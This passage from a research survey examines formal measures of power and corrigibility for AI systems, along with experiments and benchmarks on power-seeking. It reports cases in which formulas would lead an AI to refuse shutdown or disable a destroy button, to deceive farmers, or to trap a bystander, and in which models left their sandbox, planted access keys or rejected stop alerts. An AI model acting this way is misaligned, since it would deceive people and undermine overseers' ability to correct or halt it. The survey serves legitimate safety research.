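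Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no precise definition, or at least none useful for this purpose. Our ordinary notion of manipulation treats a person's free will as the original source of her choices, which a manipulator replaces with his own will. Everybody's wishes have causes, though, and an AI that understood a person well enough could trace hers to her upbringing, her hormones and whatever she had just read. The better the AI understood her, the less sense it could make of a distinction between choices that came from her own will and choices that came from a manipulator's.

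A commenter replied that we can describe deception without mentioning free will, as one agent giving another false beliefs and benefiting when the other acts on them. This seems right, and it would cover a false flood forecast but not the drug, which need not give Mara any false beliefs.

### Serving yesterday's and tomorrow's principal

People's values also change without interference, so Harms gave the principal a separate score for each moment and had the AI maximise the average. This makes the AI serve all her past and future selves equally, which can give it a reason to refuse to shut down.

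Suppose an AI has a principal for ten days. Her power is 2/3 on any day when it carries out her order, and 0 on any day when it disobeys or is already switched off. On the third day she orders it to shut down for good. If it obeys, she has power on three of the ten days, and her average power is 0.2. If it refuses but obeys all her other orders, she has power on nine days, and the average is 0.6. Evidence that she will still want it switched off tomorrow makes no difference, because the formula takes the values of each future self from Q.

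For the same reason, an AI might refuse to spend resources that the principal's future self could want. It might also keep following an order after the principal changed their mind. If the AI could best carry out Monday's order by turning everything into paperclips, the principal's Monday self would still count as much as any later self who regretted the order. Harms wasn't sure that this was always bad, since the AI would also keep following an order to make the world good if the principal later developed a brain tumour.

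The comparison with doing nothing also works badly over long periods. If the AI had done nothing, its principal would probably have replaced it with another AI. If the replacement would have changed the principal's values over the years, the similarity term gives the original AI a reason to change them in the same way.

Harms proposed that the AI estimate the current time from its clock and memories, and give the most weight to its principal at that time. If the third day in the ten-day example has 90% of the weight and the later days share the rest, obeying the shutdown order now scores 0.6 and refusing scores about 0.07.

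A reader worried that an AI that cared only about the principal as she is today would alter itself to serve that version of her forever. Harms replied that the AI won't do this if the principal's order suggests that she wants it to stay responsive to her future self. But Harms conceded there would be a problem if almost everybody in Q who would say "make paperclips" wanted only paperclips. This is plausible, because Q favours simple values like that one.

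### Bad descriptions and bad goals

The ruinous AI also shows that the value-based measure fails as a description of power, even if nobody tries to maximise it. If Mara always asks for what she wants, this AI poisons the valley whatever she wants, so on Goldman's analysis she has no power over what happens there. Yet her score on the measure is 4/3, twice her score with an obedient AI. The positive term includes combinations of face and order that don't occur, which is the same error that credited her with some power over the gate when a spiteful neighbour was watching her face.

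We can correct this error by letting her face change with her order in both terms. The measure is then E[v(f(v, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))], which is 0 with the ruinous AI and 2/3 with the obedient one. But it is also 2/3 with an AI that ignores her order and reads her face, and Harms designed the original measure to exclude such cases.

The corrected measure still gives 4/3 for spiteful obedience, which is defensible as a description. If the AI will wreck the schools and clinics whenever Mara asks for a park, more depends on what she asks for, just as more depends on her sluice gate than on her porch lamp. People would normally say this gives her more power, but it doesn't follow that anyone should want an AI to increase her power this way.

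Dropping the subtracted term makes the measure a better goal for an AI, because the AI can no longer gain anything by making outcomes worse. But the measure then describes power less accurately. Harms included the subtraction so that zero would mean having no power, and without it Mara's power over a rusted gate rises from 0 back to 1/2.

The formula for corrigibility has a flaw that matters only when someone uses it to measure an AI's corrigibility. An AI that jams Mara's working lever and leaves her wishes alone scores −1/2 for both empowerment and corrigibility. If it also drugs her, so that the similarity score falls to 0.69, its corrigibility score rises to about −0.35. An auditor who relied on the formula would therefore rate an AI that jammed the lever and drugged her as more corrigible than one that only jammed the lever. An AI that maximised the formula would not jam the lever or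 drug her, because it could score 0 by doing nothing.

A measure that is safe for an auditor to use can become a goal if people use it to make choices. If a company tested a thousand AI systems and released the one that scored highest on the original formula for users' power, it would favour systems that behaved like the ruinous AI, even if none of them had tried to raise its score.

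## Power over others and the disempowerment of humanity

The measures described so far score one agent at a time and treat everyone else as part of that agent's environment. Tarsney's example of friends ordering pizza shows what this leaves out. The friends all happen to like mushrooms and green peppers, but each has absolute power over the toppings because the others would go along with any suggestion.

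The friends couldn't all use this power at once to get different pizzas, but the definition doesn't require that. Suppose one of them, Ben, insists on ham from now on. The others lose all their power over the toppings, while Ben's power stays the same because it was already complete. So on this definition nobody has gained power, although most people would say that Ben has taken charge.

Tarsney finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Ana can then have the power to get olives only if Ben lacks the power to stop her, so an agent that seeks power will to some extent seek to take it from others. Tarsney leaves to later work the question of when disempowering others would be useful for most goals.

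### POWER in games

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extends Turner's measure to several agents at once, in a project that Turner supervised. How well you could do on a team project depends on your teammates. They might carry out your every wish, sabotage everything you try, or pursue goals of their own. Stavrianos therefore takes each player's strategy as given and defines a player's POWER as

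POWER = E[max over *a* of E[reward from *a*, given the other players' strategies]]

Here *a* is an action available to the player. The inner average is taken over what the others may want and do, and the outer average over the player's possible goals.

The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number. In a penalty kick, for example, the kicker shoots left or right, and the goalkeeper dives left or right. If they choose the same side, the goalkeeper gets 1 and the kicker 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. In this table, the goalkeeper dives each way half the time.

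| How often the kicker shoots left | Kicker's POWER | Goalkeeper's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 70% of the time | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The kicker's POWER is the same in every row because it depends on what the goalkeeper does. The goalkeeper's POWER falls as the kicker becomes harder to predict. In the last row the players are at a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither could do better by changing only their own strategy, and their POWER adds up to exactly 1.

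Stavrianos proves that this holds for every constant-sum game. The players' POWER adds up to at least the constant, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium. This is because the players' actual payoffs add up to the constant, and no player's POWER is less than his payoff. The sum can therefore be larger only if some player could do better by playing differently. Two beginners at chess both have the power to win, since either could beat the other by playing perfectly. When both players are already perfect, neither can improve on the result by changing strategy. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter.

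One reader found this obvious, since playing better in a game that not everyone can win reduces the other players' chances. Turner replied that he had expected the players' POWER to sum to a constant however well they played, and was surprised to be wrong.

Some of the lost POWER was never much use to anyone. A beginner who can't find the winning moves is like the woman in front of the locked safe, and most people wouldn't say the beginner loses power when her opponent takes lessons.

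The restriction to constant-sum games is a bigger limitation. If Mara's reward and the farmer's always add up to 1, her reward for each outcome is 1 minus his, so her goal can't change unless his does. The theorem therefore covers only players whose goals are exact opposites, which excludes players whose goals vary independently. People worry about AI systems whose goals are unlike ours, but few such goals would be the exact opposite of ours. Stavrianos treats constant-sum games as one end of a spectrum. At the other end, players with identical goals can probably all have as much POWER as they would if they could choose everyone's actions. Stavrianos leaves the cases in between for later research.

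Taking the other players' strategies as given also leaves out the power to change them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off her steering wheel has fewer options than before, but she has forced her opponent to swerve. Turner acknowledged this kind of power and set it aside as a separate problem.

### A human and a faster learner

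In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) simulated two agents with unrelated goals, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human first learns the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moves at random. The human's policies then stay fixed while the AI learns its best policy for each combination of its goal and the human's. The AI's POWER is how well its policies do on average, and the human's is how well the fixed policies do once the AI has adapted to them.

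They justify this order by assuming that AIs will learn much faster than humans, just as humans learn much faster than evolution. The slower learner seems to stand still from the faster one's point of view. Freezing the human's policies also avoids a technical problem. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and the players' POWER may differ between them, so assuming that both agents play optimally doesn't always give a single value for each player's POWER.

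The agents live on a grid, and at each step they can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. The experimenters calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 means that situations rank in the same order of POWER for both agents, and a negative correlation means that situations with more POWER for one tend to have less for the other. On a grid of nine cells, identical goals gave a correlation of 1 and unrelated goals gave about −0.5. The agents' rewards had to have a correlation of about 0.2 to bring the POWER correlation up to zero, although that figure depends on how the experimenters mixed the goals.

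These are the results for unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

If short-sighted agents can't share a cell, each has less POWER when the other blocks it from an adjacent cell. Both do better apart, so their interests conflict less. With far-sighted agents, the same rule increases the conflict, because the AI can now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER is highest in the positions that let it do this. Harris and simonsdsuo were surprised that the advantage of trapping the human appeared fairly suddenly, once γ rose above about 0.9.

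The two scores of −0.45 therefore describe different situations, which the correlation alone doesn't distinguish. In one, the agents would agree to keep out of each other's way, and in the other, the AI benefits from locking the human up.

Surprisingly, the agents' interests conflict even when they can pass through each other. This seems to result from how the experimenters assigned the goals. Each state of the model records where both agents are, and each state has its own random reward, so the human cares as much about where the AI is as about where she is. If each agent cared only about its own cell, and they could share cells, neither agent's POWER would depend on where the other was, and the correlation would be zero. So these results don't show that agents with unrelated goals will conflict when neither cares what the other does.

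When the agents could share cells, the human lost POWER if the AI was well placed. But the AI's own POWER also hardly depended on the human's position, so the AI had little to gain by moving the human somewhere worse. The dead-end corridor is much closer to what people fear about AI systems, because there the AI gains by limiting what the human can do.

A real person who kept getting trapped would learn to avoid the corridor, but the simulated human never learns anything after the AI arrives. Harris thinks the set-up is a useful model of a distant future in which AIs learn far faster than people, but less useful for the period before that. When a reader asked about chess, Harris conceded that the set-up is also of little use for understanding that game. The match would be between a superintelligent AI and somebody who had learned against random moves. The reader also pointed out that a player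 whose pieces control the centre of the board seems to have a kind of power, even though her only goal is to win. Her position is strong because she can respond to whatever her opponent does, and averaging over goals doesn't measure this directly.

### How much harm one agent could do

A team may want to know which of its members could ruin everyone else's work. For this purpose, Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define the power of one agent over another as

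(the second agent's expected reward if everyone behaves as usual) − (the same agent's expected reward if the first agent spends one step doing whatever harms it most)

In their simplest game, you and a partner each choose between working together, working safely and attacking. These are your rewards when your partner is working together with you, and when your partner attacks:

| Your choice | Partner behaves as usual | Partner attacks | Partner's power over you |
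|---|---|---|---|
| Work together | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Work safely | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Li and Dennis then subtract some fraction, λ, of this power from the reward. Working together is worth 3 − 3λ and working safely is worth 2, so working safely is better if λ is more than 1/3. If you would lose the same ten points whatever your partner did, your partner has no power over you.

They tested this on two simulated cooks, who could use a shared pot or walk further to pots of their own. The cooks worked fastest when one of them used the shared pot, but then the other could spoil her soup by adding the wrong ingredient. Cooks trained only to make soup scored about 105 points, and the power that each cook's partner had over her added up to more than 200 over a whole session. Cooks trained with λ = 0.25 scored about 94, and the total power over each was about 80. In another version, the wrong ingredient caused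 an explosion that lost the cooks 100,000 points. Training with a much smaller λ again lowered their score by about a tenth, and it reduced the average power over each cook from more than 100,000 to less than 150.

This measure is useful for planning a kitchen because people can use it without suspecting the other cook. She could do the same damage whether she is clumsy, hacked or newly resentful, so reducing her power protects against all three.

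### Being decisive in a vote

The voting-power indices of Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf measure a different kind of influence, the chance that a voter would be decisive if everybody else voted yes or no at random. Suppose that Lena, Omar and Piet vote by majority rule on whether to raise the water tax. Lena's vote is decisive only if the other two disagree, which happens half the time.

| Rule | Lena | Omar | Piet | Total |
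|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority decides | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| The tax rises only if all three agree | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Lena decides alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Lena abolishes majority rule and decides alone, she gains 1/2, while Omar and Piet together lose 1. If the three replace unanimity with majority rule, they all gain. So one person's gain in this kind of power need not equal what the others lose, even when people are deciding the same question and may disagree about it.

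The measure assumes random voting, so it is better suited to judging a constitution than to predicting what will happen next year. If Omar and Piet always vote the same way, Lena is never decisive under majority rule, but her score is still 1/2.

### Three ways to disempower humanity

The argument that AI systems will seek power is meant to end with people losing theirs. Bales distinguishes three things this could mean.

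*Domination* is illegitimate power over people. Power over someone can be legitimate. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their good. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to make good lives for themselves, for instance by getting food and shelter and forming relationships. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over how civilisation develops, whether people would have exercised that influence through a democracy or a dictator.

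People could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines that humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation. People might live well and take orders from nobody, yet have no say in most of what happens. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because that depends partly on how bad it would be.

Disenfranchisement is also hard to detect by measuring each person's power separately. In a referendum with a million people voting at random, each voter has less than a one in a thousand chance of deciding the result. If an AI began to ignore the result, each voter would lose only that small chance, but together they would lose all control over the decision.

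Bales shows that "power" has two senses in the argument that AI systems will gain power and people will therefore lose it. The argument assumes that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. This is true of domination, since whenever one agent dominates, another is dominated. But the reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power are about power-to, which one agent can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains money that she can use for many purposes, and her patients gain years of healthy life.

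There are two better ways to reach the conclusion. First, an AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. The AI would have to be strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. Bales calls this range of abilities the Goldilocks zone and thinks it might not exist. The argument is also simplest if force serves the AI better than trade. But fighting people is risky, since they would have their own AI systems to help, and nations often find it cheaper to buy each other's goods than to invade.

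Second, an AI might disempower people without trying to control them. It could use up land, energy or factories that they need, or change the world in ways that make it harder for them to live in. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz observed that somebody who plants trees or poisons a forest decides what later generations can do, and Bales expects the same of AI systems. This argument depends on how many resources the AI's goal calls for, and doesn't require the AI to need or fear people. A system whose goal is to give advice on one share trade within the next minute needs few resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, could always use more.

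Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would follow only from extreme assumptions about how capable and ambitious AI systems will be, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

### Thorstad's objection and a reply

In the 2026 paper that introduced Dreamland, Thorstad points out that Turner's theorem doesn't use any of the three notions that Bales describes. Agents that want to save the whales, drink green tea or benefit humanity could all have reason to seek POWER. So proving that agents seek POWER doesn't prove that they will disempower anyone.

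Turner and his co-authors conjectured that agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. One possible defense is that an agent keeps the most options open by taking as many resources as possible. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, replies that getting rid of human control might close options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Even if getting rid of human control kept more options open, the agent might have other goals that mattered more to it.

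This objection succeeds against the claim that the theorem alone shows AI is dangerous, but it is less damaging to the wider argument. Bales's three notions describe what people could lose, whereas POWER describes what an AI could gain, so there is no reason to expect them to match. The wider argument depends on whether the gain would cause the loss. It would if the AI and the people around it needed the same scarce resources, wanted to use them differently, and weren't willing to give way. Tarsney's remark about rivalry and Bales's second route both depend on conditions like these. The theorem can explain why agents with many different goals would want the scarce resources, but someone still has to show that the other conditions hold.

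People could lose their power even to a benevolent AI. An AI that wanted to benefit humanity might decide that it could run hospitals, courts and parliaments better than people do, and take them over. If it was right, people would live longer and more comfortably, but they would have lost their influence over how civilisation develops, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. Whether they would also be dominated depends on what makes power legitimate. On one view that Bales discusses, power over people is legitimate if it is used for their benefit. On Pettit's view, that isn't enough if the AI could ignore their interests whenever it liked. Bales cites Robert Sparrow as arguing that people should avoid being in this position even if the AI never takes advantage of it.

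A defender of Thorstad could answer that a world run by a kind and competent AI might not be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith's argument requires that it be one. This seems right. The reply to Thorstad shows that seeking power for good reasons can still disempower people, but we need a further argument to show that this would be as bad as people worried about AI takeover say.

### The gate owner and the farmer

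Two of the tests with Mara's sluice gate are about other people's power. In one, the gate's owner moves it whenever Mara asks, but could stop tomorrow. To apply the measures, suppose that Mara is equally likely to want the gate open or shut, and that getting what she wants is worth 1 to her. Her POWER is calculated using Stavrianos's method, which takes the owner's behaviour as given.

| | Mara's POWER | Owner's power over her (Li and Dennis) | Best the owner could do for her minus the worst |
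|---|---|---|---|
| She works the gate, and he can't touch it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| He moves it whenever she asks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but a court would reverse nine in ten refusals | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| He always sets it against her wishes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mara's POWER is the same in the first three rows, so on its own it fails the test of goodwill. Tarsney's definition fails in the same way. Li and Dennis's measure does better because it shows how much the owner could take from her. It also shows why the court matters. With the court, Mara still depends on the owner to move the gate, but he can seldom get away with refusing.

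That measure gives the wrong answer in the last row. The owner is already doing his worst, so he can't make things any worse for her, and the measure puts his power over her at zero. In the ordinary sense, a jailer doesn't lose power over a prisoner by treating him as badly as possible. Comparing the best the owner could do for her with the worst he could do to her gives the right answer in all four rows. Li and Dennis didn't need this comparison because they were studying agents that were already cooperating.

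In the other test, Mara can close a gate and cut off the water that a farmer downstream needs. She has a lot of power over him, measured by the difference between the best and the worst she could do to him, whether or not she would ever use it. Her own POWER over the gate doesn't capture this, because it would be the same if the gate fed an empty pond. The farmer's POWER doesn't capture it either if we assume that she leaves the gate open.

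We also have to consider what she could do over a long enough period. If his crops need water on a hundred mornings and each dry morning destroys 1% of the harvest, she can destroy only 1% in one morning, but she could destroy all of it by keeping the gate shut all season. An AI system that controlled a country's water supply might likewise do little damage in its first minute of disobedience. Li and Dennis count only one step of bad behaviour and suggest studying longer periods in later work.

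None of these comparisons distinguishes Allen's basketball coach from a kidnapper who could do the players equal harm. That is the right result for a measure of power over people, since both have it. Deciding whether the players are dominated requires knowing whether they agreed to the arrangement and whether they can end it.

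## Estimating power in simulations and language models

Mara's valley is small enough that power in it can be calculated by hand, but an AI that acts on a measure of power, or an auditor who applies one to a real system, has to estimate power across more situations than anyone could list. Some researchers have estimated human power in order to give simulated AIs the goal of increasing it. Others have tried to measure how much power language models have, or how often they try to get more.

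### Human power as a goal

The metric that Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2025 has three steps. The first defines a goal as a set of situations, such as all those in which Mara's gate is open at noon. She achieves the goal if one of them occurs. The list of goals must be broad enough that every possible outcome achieves at least one of them, and the AI never tries to guess which goal she has.

The next step allows for human limits. For each goal *g*, the AI predicts what she would do if she had it. It assumes that she acts out of habit with probability ν and otherwise plans imperfectly:

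P(action) = ν × P(action from habit) + (1 − ν) × P(action from imperfect planning)

Her plans depend on what she expects other people to do, including which social norms they will follow. A number β sets how reliably she picks the action that looks best to her. The AI uses these predictions and its own plans to calculate V(g), her real chance of achieving *g*.

The last step combines the goals into one number, in bits:

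power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals, and ζ is usually 2. Someone who can choose among *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power, which is also her channel-capacity empowerment if each goal is a separate outcome. The two measures differ when she makes mistakes.

Suppose an AI offers her a menu of options that each achieve a different goal. If β is 3, she picks the option she wants about twenty times as often as each of the others.

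| Options on the menu | Chance she picks the one she wants | Power (bits) | Channel-capacity empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.51 | 6.64 |

An AI that maximised her channel-capacity empowerment would keep adding options. Heitzig and Potham's AI would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 when ζ = 2. That still seems too many, since she would get the wrong thing nearly half the time. Raising ζ to 3 cuts the menu to nine or ten options. Someone therefore has to decide how much reliability matters compared with variety, and Heitzig and Potham chose ζ = 2 partly because it has convenient mathematical properties.

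Allowing for mistakes also gives the AI a reason to ask a person to confirm her order. If she is patient and gives the wrong order one time in ten, the AI would ask her to confirm twice according to the 2025 paper, but once according to Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, which derives a revised metric from a list of axioms. The revised metric also counts the delay in the round where she succeeds.

### Combining people's power

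To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham take the sum inside each person's logarithm, X, which is roughly the number of goals she can achieve. The AI's reward at each moment is

reward = −(1/X₁^ξ + 1/X₂^ξ + …)^η

They set ξ to 1 to stop the AI from taking away anyone's last remaining choice to benefit someone else. An η slightly above 1 discourages large swings in power over time but doesn't affect which of two distributions is better at a given moment.

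Suppose Lena, Omar and Piet can each bring about either of two outcomes with certainty, so each person's fraction is 1/2 and the total is 1.5. The AI tries to keep this total low. If it takes away one of Lena's options, her fraction rises by 1/2, to 1. Omar's fraction always falls by less than 1/2, however many options he gains, so his gain alone is never enough to offset her loss. But if Omar and Piet both end up with five options, the total is 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the AI would leave Lena with only one option.

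The 2026 paper proves that the AI would not take away a person's last choice in exchange for gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with one bit each. When ξ is 1, this guarantee covers gains to only one other person. Protecting Lena's last choice against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20, and the AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

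Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid with one robot and one person. The person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. It first learned how a person would try to reach each square, then which of its actions increased her power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

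This shows that an AI can be helpful without guessing what a person wants. But every goal in the experiment was a place for her to stand, so opening the door was almost certain to score well. The experiment also had only one person, so it didn't test the formula for combining people's power.

### What the metric would encourage

Heitzig and Potham also found that one unwelcome consequence is that an AI might gain more power than the people it helps. Suppose it opens a series of boxes, each with five switches that control different things, and people can read the labels on only two of the five. The AI hands over those two and moves on, because handing over the others would take time without helping anyone. After ten boxes, people control 20 switches and the AI controls 30. The metric doesn't penalise this because it counts only human power. If the next box opened only after someone had flipped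 the leftover switches, the AI would flip them.

The AI might also deceive people. Suppose two farmers share a stream, and each can take a lot of water or hold back.

| | Chance of a good harvest |
|---|---|
| Both take a lot | 1/6 each |
| One takes a lot and the other holds back | 1 for the taker, 1/3 for the other |
| Both hold back | 3/4 each |

If each farmer knows what the other will do, one takes a lot and the other holds back. If ζ is 2 and each farmer's only goal is a good harvest, the fractions add up to 1 + 9 = 10. If the AI convinces each farmer that the other will take a lot, both hold back and the total falls to about 3.6. Both then have a fairly good chance of a good harvest, but only because each believes something false. Heitzig and Potham suggest that deceiving the farmers might be justified, or that designers could add a penalty for it.

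They also expect the AI to protect itself. It will usually let a person pause it, but will disable a button that would destroy it, because she would then permanently lose its help. In one of their examples, she can achieve about 100 goals with its help and presses each button 1% of the time when she can. The AI then disables the destroy button no matter how many goals she could achieve alone. If she would press that button 0.1% of the time, the AI leaves it working only if she could achieve at least 92 goals without help. Harms, by contrast, wanted an AI that would let its principal switch it off.

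Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the logs of an AI already in use to estimate how much power its users keep. They compare how often people get what they are trying to get with how often they would get it by chance. The further the first figure is above the second, the higher the estimate. If a website shows everyone the same film and 95% of them happen to want it, both figures are 95% and the estimate is 0. The method handles luck well, but someone still has to work out from the logs what each user was trying to do.

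### Helping one person at another's expense

Earlier projects gave an assistant the goal of increasing a user's channel-capacity empowerment. This is hard to calculate outside small examples, so in 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues instead used the variance of the user's final position after random moves. In a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 10, the variance is 25 if she is equally likely to finish at either end, and 10 if she is equally likely to finish on any of the eleven squares. Two distant destinations therefore score higher than eleven that include both.

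These projects also assumed that the assistant and its user were alone, or that anyone else was an opponent. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander. The two people's goals didn't conflict, and in the example grids both could stand on the same goal square. The assistant learned to raise the user's estimated influence, and in all four example grids it reduced the bystander's. In one grid, it blocked a hallway with a box.

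A later revision of the paper generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each kind of assistant. It counted a bystander as disempowered if she had less influence over the next three moves, on average, than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random. It also tested assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when it maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it infers the user's goal |
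|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from outside the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowerment isn't the only objective with this problem. In the last two rows, the assistant that inferred a specific goal and tried to help with it was much worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that it froze her because her movements interfered with its plan. The other assistant calculated the user's influence on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

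The percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In some layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there. She counted as disempowered, presumably because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, but she had lost no power compared with having no assistant. Blocking or freezing her would count as disempowering her on either comparison.

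Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less, and the right balance between the two remained unknown.

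A plain sum also gives the bystander little protection. If she has two options and the user has nine, leaving her with only one lowers the sum by one bit, so the total still rises if the user ends up with more than eighteen. With ξ at 1, Heitzig and Potham's formula would rule out this trade however much the user gained. It might therefore limit the user even more than the plain sum does.

### The influence of language models

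A language model that browses websites can write almost anything and read almost anything in reply, which makes its power hard to calculate. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced EELMA, a method that estimates this power from records of what an agent did. The researchers wanted to evaluate AI agents without writing a test for every goal.

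EELMA estimates *effective empowerment*, which is the average of

log₂ [P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state)]

Effective empowerment is how much better one can predict a later state by knowing the agent's action as well as its present situation. Unlike channel-capacity empowerment, it depends on what the agent actually does. If Mara opens her gate on half of all mornings, chosen at random, she scores 1 bit, but if she leaves it alone all year, she scores 0. Effective empowerment therefore fails the test of unused power, for much the same reason as Dahl's study of who got their way in New Haven. Song and colleagues reduce this problem by giving agents many different goals so that their actions vary, although the estimate doesn't use the goals.

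Counting how often each state follows each action doesn't work well when the same state can be described in many ways. EELMA therefore converts text into lists of numbers that are similar for different descriptions of the same state. It then learns two scores for distinguishing the real later observation from decoys taken from other records. One score uses only the present observation, and the other also uses the agent's action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores for the real observation.

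Song and colleagues tested their estimates on text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions of the grid, direct counting was typically off by 0.30 bits and EELMA by 0.05 bits.

The paper then compares effective empowerment scores with success on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the four sites, models with higher scores earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not finding the right page. With all the sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

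On the site that imitated Reddit, Qwen did badly at its tasks but scored about as high as o3. In 40% of its attempts, it left the simulation for outside websites such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues reasonably treat this as inflating a measure of ability. But anyone worried about AI systems getting out of control would want a measure of power to rise when a model leaves the environment it is supposed to work in.

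A model can also get a high power score by making errors. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen on simulated customer-service work. For an airline, the larger models had higher power scores and did the work better. For a shop, where all three nearly always failed, the smallest model had the highest score. The smaller models made up invalid commands, and each command produced a different error message, so the models' actions predicted what they would see next. This is like the board of useless switches that gave its user 9 bits.

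The score did pick out one important event, a successful login. In a modified shopping site, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the administrator's controls. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (The true value can't be below 0, so the negative figure is an approximation error.) EELMA had no input marking logins as important, so a monitor could use the method to notice when an AI gains access to something important.

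### Counting attempts to gain power

Other researchers test whether AI systems try to get power. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, define power-seeking as attempting to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what a task requires. They had seven models work as administrators of a Linux computer. For example, a model asked to set up remote access would be seeking power if it also added its own key to get back in later.

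Each run consisted of ten tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Some runs included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and some included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Each model did ten runs with neither message, ten with only the threat, ten with only the warning, and ten with both, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. Another AI model then read the records and flagged power-seeking.

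| Instructions | Tasks flagged, out of 700 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 14 | 2.00% |
| Threat of termination | 7 | 1.00% |
| Warning about shortcuts | 15 | 2.14% |
| Both | 15 | 2.14% |

Human reviewers agreed with 40 of the 51 flags. After a correction for false alarms, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 1.54% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.03%. Much of Gemini's behaviour was probably confusion. It could see the names of later tasks, so it guessed what they involved and started on them without instructions. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs.

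Azarm and colleagues are less sure how much power-seeking the judge missed. Human reviewers found none in the unflagged tasks they sampled, and Azarm and colleagues assumed there was none in any of the 2,749. If the judge had missed power-seeking in even 1% of those tasks, there would be about 27 cases in addition to the 40.

The low rates also leave out the most striking result, the models' refusals to stop work when told to. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, demanding a signed message, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts as attempts to trick it. Azarm and colleagues scored this separately as resistance to changing goals, although their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight. The refusals were partly excusable because, as Claude objected,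 the alerts came as ordinary user messages. The researchers had no way to send a system message in the middle of a conversation. Even so, the rates would not be low if these refusals counted as power-seeking.

### Capacity and tendency

SysAdmin measures a tendency to seek power, while the formal definitions measure a capacity, and an AI can have one without the other. Suppose two AIs work for the company that controls ten water gates. The administrator AI has full access to the controls but only ever repairs printers. The helpdesk AI has no access, but it tries to break into the controls during every task and fails.

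| | Administrator AI | Helpdesk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Channel-capacity empowerment over the gates | 10 bits | 0 |
| Effective empowerment over the gates | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks in which it seeks power | 0% | 100% |

The company can learn only from the helpdesk AI's conduct that it should not give that AI more access. But the administrator AI is the one that could flood the valley tomorrow if a hacker took it over or an update changed its aims. To decide how closely to guard it, the company needs a measure of capacity. Effective empowerment doesn't distinguish the two AIs, because neither has moved a gate.

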